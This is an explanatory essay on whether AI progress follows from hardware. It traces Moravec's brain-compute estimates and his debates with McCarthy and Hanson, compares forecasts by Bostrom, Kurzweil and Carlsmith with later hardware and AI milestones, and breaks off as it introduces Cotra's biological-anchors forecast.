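# Does AI follow from computing power? The claim that enough hardware is sufficient, and the historical evidence

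## What does it mean to say that hardware is enough?

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". AI needs both hardware (processors and memory) and programs (the instructions that the hardware carries out). Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about which of the two holds AI back. Some, most famously the roboticist Hans Moravec, expect the programs to follow once fast machines are cheap and common. Others think AI needs new ideas, and that fast machines achieve little without them. The answer matters for forecasting AI, because engineers can project the growth of hardware some years ahead, but nobody can do the same for ideas.

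### Compute as a rate and as a total

Compute is the field's word for computing power, and it can mean either a rate or a total. The rate is the number of operations a machine performs each second. Moravec expressed it in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Current writers mostly use FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is the number of operations a whole task takes. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in 28 hours. A machine a thousand times slower needs a little over three years to perform the same total.

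Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple numerical units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network does its task well. Training compute is the total computation this adjustment takes. Running the trained network takes more compute each time someone uses it. Training a language model has two stages, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining fits the model to a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. A hand-written chess program has no training stage, so its compute goes into choosing moves.

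The difference between running and training matters for any comparison with the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, so they bear on what it would take to run a mind. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, it performs about 6 × 10²² in twenty years. A computer that matches the brain's rate, and learns no more efficiently than a child does, would need the same twenty years to learn what an adult knows. A researcher who wants to see the result within a month, fix the mistakes and try again needs a machine about 240 times faster.

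### Methods, tuning and effective compute

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result, and the same algorithm can run on a slow machine or a fast one. In this debate, an insight means a new method rather than the tuning of an old one. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one item at a time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports no benefit for training from multi-query attention, a later modification of the transformer.

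The line between insight and tuning is less clear than that pair suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new language-model methods and extrapolated from small experiments to large training runs. Most of the gain came from two changes: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and Chinchilla rebalancing, which altered only the ratio between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Someone who counts the rebalancing as tuning will conclude that AI has needed fewer insights than someone who counts it as an insight.

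Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers combine it with hardware into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improved methods to train a better one in 2026. With the 2025 methods, the company would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so that is the newer model's effective compute in 2025 terms. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from physical compute and about 3.3 from better methods.

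That division depends on how much compute the company uses to compare the methods. In Davidson's example, the company could also try the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The result might match what the old methods do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a 2.5-fold gain. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Part of the gain that seems to come from a method is then due to the compute that made the method effective.

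"Algorithmic" is also a loose term. In practice, analysts apply it to any improvement that added compute doesn't explain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed measurements, that much of this remainder comes from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* largely agrees about data, and estimates the yearly algorithmic gain at several-fold, with very wide error bars. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without BERT, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

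### Four claims and a rival

People who say that AI follows from hardware may mean any of four things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that hardware is necessary, meaning that no program would have worked below some level of computing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this claim to explain why AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had machines of about 10⁶ operations per second and human-like performance seemed to need at least 10¹⁴. The claim accounts for that failure but leaves open what happens once machines are fast enough.

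A bolder claim is that hardware determines how fast AI improves. Moravec (1998) held in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. On this view, progress may still require new methods throughout, provided that they are easy to find and computing power is the limiting factor.

The sufficiency claim is that enough hardware, with many people trying, will produce AI without any rare insight. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument for this claim in order to examine it. The argument is that processing power beyond that of the human brain will become inexpensive within several decades, that somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before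 2060. The price matters because cheap machines would let thousands of people make thousands of attempts, while a single supercomputer would allow only a few attempts by a few teams. The argument accepts that new ideas are needed, but assumes that competent people will find them if enough of them look.

Critics usually attack that supposition. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same work, suggested that AI research may suffer from serial bottlenecks. An experiment has to finish before the next one can build on it, and ten times as many people may not have rare insights ten times as often. Ten thousand researchers working for one year would then achieve less than a thousand researchers working for ten years. As evidence, Sandberg cited the fact that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold,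 without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The comparison is weakened because it stops in 2010, before neural networks took over the field, and because there is no scale that could show a billionfold gain in intelligence.

The most ambitious claim is that growth in hardware itself brings forth the insights. If that is right, even rare ideas are no objection to sufficiency, because the hardware supplies them too. There are several ways it could happen. Sandberg mentioned larger datasets, programs that evolve new algorithms, and the spread of computers drawing more clever people into the subject. A more direct route runs through experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli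 uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling compute alone then speeds up progress by about 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. The exponents are a modelling choice, but in any formula of this form, better methods depend partly on hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in that investment slows algorithmic progress too.

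Hardware may matter mostly for finding out that an idea is good, rather than for having the idea. Epoch AI gives the example of training language models to reason at length before they answer. This would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but it became very important with models the size of GPT-4. Somebody could have had the idea years earlier and dropped it after a fair test.

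The opposing view is that progress depends on new ideas. McCarthy thought in 2007 that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He thought that when a machine needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers have not understood the task. He also described a middle position, that AI requires both much faster computers and new ideas, which makes hardware necessary but not sufficient.

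### What each view predicts

The claims differ on how long a capability takes to appear once the hardware is sufficient. They also differ on what happens when someone runs an old method on a new machine, or a new method on an old machine.

| View | Lag after hardware suffices | Old method, new machine | New method, old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware is necessary | No prediction | No prediction | Fails below the minimum |
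| Hardware sets the pace | Short | Improves about as fast as the machines do | Gains little |
| Hardware and many people suffice | Two or three decades at most, once machines are cheap | May stall, but somebody soon finds a replacement | Fails below the threshold |
| Hardware brings forth insights | Short, with new methods soon after the machines that can test them | May stall until the new methods come | Either result is possible |
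| Progress waits on ideas | Long and unpredictable | Levels off well short of the goal | Achieves most of what it does on a new machine |

The last column provides a good test for the dispute between pace and ideas. If a modern program does well on an antique computer, that computer could always have run it. But the program's inventors may have needed thousands of experiments on fast machines to find it, and in that case its success on old hardware is no evidence against the claim that hardware produces insights.

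If the lag is long, machines keep improving while the method is missing. This creates a hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but that nobody can use until somebody finds a better method. Suppose a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If somebody writes it just when a large project can afford such a machine, the project can run one copy. If it takes another twenty years, and the speed that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months, the same money runs about ten thousand copies on the first day. Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive either early and gradually, limited by the supply of hardware, or late and abruptly.

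Definitions of "overhang" vary. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for this last situation, in which there is enough hardware for many powerful systems by the time the software exists. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses its term for any situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. This definition fits historical cases better because it does not presuppose human-level AI. The post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several incompatible definitions, and recommends defining the term each time or avoiding it.

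### Enough for which method?

"Sufficient hardware" has no meaning until we specify a method, because different methods need different amounts of computation. Bostrom's estimates show how widely the requirement can vary. To estimate what imitating the brain neuron by neuron would take, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec had reached a figure of 10¹⁴ by starting with the retina, whose work computers could already reproduce, and scaling its requirement up to the whole brain. The lower figure holds only if programmers know how to replace a group of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job with less computation. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom added an estimate of about 2 × 10¹⁹ for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail used by Blue Brain, a project to simulate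 brain tissue with realistically shaped neurons and their ion channels.

The highest of these figures is 200,000 times the lowest, a gap that would take about 26 years to close if hardware capacity doubled every eighteen months. All of them use the brain as the model. For chess, McCarthy estimated that a machine using brute force and known rules of thumb had to examine 200 million positions per second to beat a world champion. He expected that better understanding would one day make far fewer necessary.

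This is why Bostrom could judge the machines of the 1970s a hundred million times too slow while McCarthy judged them fast enough. Bostrom was estimating the computing power needed to imitate the brain, and McCarthy the power needed to run a program that nobody had written. Facts about neurons don't refute McCarthy's opinion, which only such a program could confirm.

The hardware view can also become untestable. When machines pass the stated threshold and no AI appears, its defenders can always say that the threshold was too low. To be testable, a claim that hardware is sufficient has to specify in advance the kind of method, the amount of compute, who will have access to it and how long they will need. Bostrom came close to this in his forecast. He specified imitation of the brain and a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he allowed up to ten years after the first such supercomputer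 for AI researchers to get similar machines. He also allowed about fifteen years, which he called a wild guess, for neuroscience to work out the brain's learning rules and initial wiring. That work requires new ideas, so the forecast could fail even if all the hardware arrived on time.

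## Who expected AI to follow from faster computers, and why?

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec was McCarthy's student at Stanford, where he wrote robot vision programs that judged distances from pairs of pictures. The laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe computer, was far too slow to do even this in real time, and Moravec concluded that the problem was the computers' speed. McCarthy thought that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs instead, and joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

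### A million times too slow

Moravec began *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) with evidence from evolution. Octopuses and mammals both became good problem-solvers, although their common ancestor had at most a primitive nerve net. Moravec argued that if trial and error produced intelligence more than once, it may be easier to build than researchers assumed. But every animal that approached human intelligence had a very large nervous system, and AI had nothing comparable.

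Moravec estimated in two ways how far the PDP-10 fell short of the human brain. He reckoned that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for one of them, so it was 1.6 million times too slow, or somewhat over 100,000 times if a program could skip parts of the picture. He also compared how many different states a brain and a computer can reach in a second. Forty billion neurons, each free to fire or not every millisecond, give 40 × 10¹² bits per second, against at most 10⁷ for the PDP-10. He settled on a factor of about a million.

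Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. In 1976, a small computer nearly as fast as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to $1 million.

Moravec used the history of flight to explain how more computing power would help. Early designers struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, whereas "with enough power anything will fly". Once clumsy aeroplanes were in the air, designers could learn from them how to build better ones. Moravec likewise expected researchers with fast machines to try methods that were impractical on a PDP-10, compare them by experiment and improve the best. He therefore claimed that computing power helps people find methods as well as run them. He also complained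 that influential researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with the laws of intelligence discovered first and the machines built afterwards.

McCarthy read the essay within weeks and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and suggested a way to check. If vision takes 1,000 operations per image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it can process one picture in about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would take about nine hours. Anyone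 who knew how to solve vision by brute force could therefore have demonstrated it on a single picture in 1976.

This is a strong argument against the idea that only speed was missing. It is weaker against the claim that speed helps people find methods. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher still looking for the right program would get only about 200 tries a year. McCarthy himself acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

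### From the retina to the brain

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec redid the estimate, starting this time from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends about a million fibres to the brain, and each fibre signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. In the 1998 version of the calculation, Moravec assumed that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection and that the retina processes about ten images a second:

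1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Working vision programs support the figure for the retina. Moravec had much less evidence for multiplying it by 100,000, which assumes that the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. In *The Universal Robot*, he expressed this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

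Readers questioned these assumptions in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His rough estimate assumed 10⁸ columns of cortical neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, with 100 signals a second along each link. That comes to 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting the switching of neurons is a poor measure of useful computation, although he had used much the same method for one of his own estimates in 1976. He accepted that the retina is untypical, and thought that this could make his figure either too high or too low.

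Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that efficiency and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

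A hundredfold error would move Moravec's forecast by only about seven years, because he believed that computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s. He expected cheap machines to reach 10⁸ MIPS in the 2020s. He thought supercomputers would get there sooner, but doubted that anyone would devote one costing tens of millions of dollars to imitating a single person when there were already so many people.

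### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many veteran AI researchers scoffed at this timetable, because decades of faster computers had done so little for AI. Moravec answered that AI researchers had not been using faster computers. By his account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because the budget for each machine fell as fast as computers improved.

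| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed the stall to falling computer prices, which gave AI researchers many more machines but left each researcher's machine no more powerful than before. Prices stopped falling around 1990, and the power available to a single program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec linked this rise to the programs that had begun to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

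The methods changed as well. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were written by hand. At 100 MIPS, they had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could choose them better than a programmer. Programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters when common computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn typefaces from examples once they passed 100. This fits the idea that faster machines lead to better methods. But researchers had also had ten more years to think, and it is impossible to tell from the sequence alone how much each factor contributed.

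Moravec's best comparison was with the few fields that did not stall, such as chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity, and chess programs went from playing atrociously in 1958 to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas, better tuning and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

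### Hanson's questions

The economist Robin Hanson found the hypothesis hopeful but asked whose computer mattered. He pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec's figures for ordinary machines do not support the hypothesis, and Moravec needed to show how powerful the most powerful machines had been. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used large parallel computers called Connection Machines before 1990.

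Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had had access to supercomputer power, and that his own robot program had gained little from running on the Connection Machine instead of a desktop computer. Moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times the power, putting it about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson observed that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worthwhile, since sharing a tenth of the money among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

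Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would certainly appear in extreme cases, "say 100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". A hundred teraops is 10¹⁴ operations per second, which was his estimate of the human brain's computing power. So even Moravec did not expect a few people with a brain-equivalent machine to produce AI promptly. He claimed only that computing power determined how fast AI progressed under the conditions of 1998.

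Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as fields where progress had followed computer speed. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they thought speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they explained their slow progress by the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. If they were right, Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields most likely to confirm his view.

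Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether hardware speed would also determine how quickly that knowledge could be acquired. Moravec did not answer directly. He wrote that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data-gathering than anyone had yet done, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply it. His reply makes data a separate requirement, which a faster processor does not meet by itself.

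A few days later, Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year. Human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, a million times more, so an ordinary workstation is fast enough after about 20 doublings. Moravec then reduced the number of researchers in the model and gave the computing budget of those he removed to those who remained. The last column below shows the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

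| Researchers | Power per researcher in year 1 | Year in which the hardware suffices | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | 14 | 140 |

Each halving of the workforce brings the date forward by about a year, if the remaining researchers finish the program by the time the machine is ready. Moravec stated this condition and did not believe ten people could meet it. He wrote that discoveries depend partly on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

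Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. It lacked what economists call a production function, here a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers achieves with machines of a given speed. With that formula and an estimate of how many trials AI requires, one could work out the best plan. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

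Tadepalli used a formula of Greenblatt's, which is a production function of this kind, but its input is the total compute spent on research rather than the size of each person's machine. Under this formula, halving the number of researchers while keeping total compute the same slows progress by about a third, so Moravec's scheme would delay AI. His scheme works only if the decisive experiments need one large machine rather than many small ones.

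### Would the programs follow?

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors. An engineer could therefore add Deep Blue's power to a high-end desktop computer for less than $6,000 and use it for things other than chess. If so, Clemmensen wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

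Clemmensen's argument covers only the price of the hardware, though it sounds like a claim that anyone with a cheap machine could build an AI. The quotation marks around "merely" suggest that he knew how much he was leaving out. The hardware's 3 million MIPS is also only a thirtieth of what Moravec thought a brain required.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Although he has a reputation for treating AI as a by-product of faster chips, he expected it to lag behind the hardware because creating the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". He inferred that self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially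 more powerful than the brain. Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude too weak. Hardware progress could then level off before reaching the required power, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

In 1998, Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and gave reasons for thinking it manageable. He thought backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, scaled badly to large ones, and he looked to the brain for better learning rules, of which there might be only two or three. The brain's initial wiring might also be fairly simple, because one region of cortex can take over the work of another. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, for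 example, that region became sensitive to visual features. These findings suggest that neuroscientists don't need to work out a separate design for every mental ability, but they don't show how long the general design will take to discover.

Bostrom was also less confident than summaries of the paper imply. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and he put the probability below 50%. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he again treated hardware and software separately, writing that human-level hardware was almost certain well before 2050 but that the time needed for the software was harder to analyse rigorously.

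Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued against using computing power to predict when AI will arrive. The wiki entry *Hans Moravec* describes a December 2021 essay in which Yudkowsky called such forecasts "the trick that never works". The essay's leading example is Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's own account of his 1988 calculations gives 2020 or 2030 as the date when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough, which is a forecast about the price of the machine, not about the program.

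The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the group, said that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, while the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every year. If both rates held for thirty years, programmers would become 32 times as productive while hardware improved a billionfold. He based his confidence on neuroscience instead. He expected researchers to have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and cited Lloyd Watts, who had built working software models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. With these models as its first stage, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise.

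### Software as the brake

One can hold the opposing view and still expect hardware to improve quickly. McCarthy thought the obstacle was programmers' lack of understanding, not the speed of computers. He pointed out in 2007 that computers had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lacked others that two-year-olds have. If speed were the obstacle, one might expect computers to acquire the simple skills of small children first.

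Moravec explained the same pattern by arguing that seeing and moving feel easy because so much of the brain works on them, so they should be the last skills that slow machines acquire. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) says the idea that existing hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. When another commentator on the 1998 paper, Wlodzislaw Duch, objected that speed would not solve the problem of representing knowledge, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times too weak. The comparison is good evidence that size matters, but elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people do, so it is poor evidence that size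 is enough.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the case about software most directly in a 2011 article written with Mark Greaves against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that to get the software for human-level AI, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought researchers had barely begun to understand the brain, so a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, which he saw no reason to expect. He described a "complexity brake": the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Faster computers help with the calculations, but on this account each advance in understanding is still harder than the last.

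Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had not addressed the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Both men accepted that a fast machine achieves little without the right program, but they disagreed about how quickly neuroscientists would learn enough to write it. McCarthy spent his career on the remaining route, building a program from scratch. That route needs no knowledge of neurons, so neither man's timetable for neuroscience is a guide to when it might succeed.

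## Did AI arrive when the hardware forecasts said it would?

Hardware mostly reached the speeds Moravec forecast when he said it would. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to exceed that within a decade and $1,000 machines to match it in the 2020s. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005. The date for cheap machines depends on how his instructions per second are converted into FLOP/s. Grace (2015) used a formula fitted to past computers, which converts his estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling a graphics card of roughly that speed, the RTX 3080, for $699. Such cards are this fast only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces.

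Moravec's price of $1,000 was very low. A computer bought at that price and used forty hours a week for three years costs about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than a person could earn. Grace thought somebody would build an AI by the time the machine cost $1 million, because a machine doing $50-an-hour work around the clock would earn that back within three years. Grace estimated that hardware matching Moravec's figure for the brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

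Kurzweil did worse on hardware. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023 (Yudkowsky, 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). Nvidia's fastest gaming card that year, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly a four-hundredth of what Kurzweil had forecast. At Grace's estimated rate of improvement, tenfold every four years, he was about ten years too early. The low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate narrows this gap but does not close it. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet come. If human-level AI arrives by then, it will have done so without the two things he was counting on, a $1,000 computer that matches the brain and detailed models of brain regions.

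The most careful estimate of the brain's speed came later, in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. His main method was to count the signals passing through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In a shorter summary, Carlsmith explains why he gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina. The retina does more than detect edges and motion, and recent neural-network models of it need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times what Moravec allowed.

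In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A single Nvidia H100 chip, available since 2022 and costing around $30,000, can do about as many operations per second in low-precision arithmetic.

| Year | Hardware | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A supercomputer passes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Chess programs beat champions, but no program plays Go at a professional level |
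| 2008 | A supercomputer passes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Researchers are just learning to train neural networks with several layers |
| 2015 | Moravec's brain-equivalent costs about $3 an hour | Networks sort photographs into categories about as accurately as people do |
| 2020 | A $10,000 chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs, and similar models help a little with routine coding |
| 2022 | One chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | ChatGPT answers general questions and writes short programs |
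| December 2026 | Frontier developers train on many thousands of such chips | AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have settled famous open problems in mathematics |

Broadly capable AI systems appeared nearly twenty years after the first supercomputer passed Moravec's figure, but almost immediately after the first $1,000 machine did. The second comparison makes his forecast look more accurate than it was, because nobody built these systems on $1,000 machines.

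### Running a mind and training one

Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith all estimated how fast a computer must be to do what a working brain does, but the methods that succeeded needed far more computation to train a system than to run it. Training a large language model of the mid-2020s can take around 10²⁶ operations. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, would need about 3,200 years to do this. To finish in a hundred days, a developer needs a machine of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten thousand times Carlsmith's estimate and a hundred thousand times Moravec's.

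The brain seems to learn with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would perform about 6 × 10²³ in twenty years, or roughly 1/160 as many. A method that learned as efficiently as a child might therefore need much smaller machines, but nobody has found one.

The threshold also varies from task to task. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, could have done that training in under three hours at full speed, but the methods and data were missing. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP, which would have occupied Roadrunner for more than three years. That put GPT-3 out of practical reach in 2008, even if people had known how to build it.

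People could have predicted early on that training a neural network would take more computation than running it, because the network learns by running on many examples, one after another. By about 2006 some people were also trying to estimate how much computation it would take to create a mind. Yudkowsky recalls somebody on the internet adding up the computation done by every brain in evolutionary history, getting about 10⁴³ operations and concluding that AI was a long way off. That person saw that creating a mind takes more computation than running one, but made the estimate for the wrong method, since engineers do not have to repeat evolution. A useful estimate required knowing which method would work and how the number of examples it needs grows with the size of the network. Researchers had measured this growth by 2020, but Moravec had no such measurements in 1998.

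### From a brain to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) built its forecast around training. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when to expect "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Carlsmith had done his research for the same project. Cotra took an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten to allow for the state of network design in 2020, which gave 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", a second of the model's activity at human speed.

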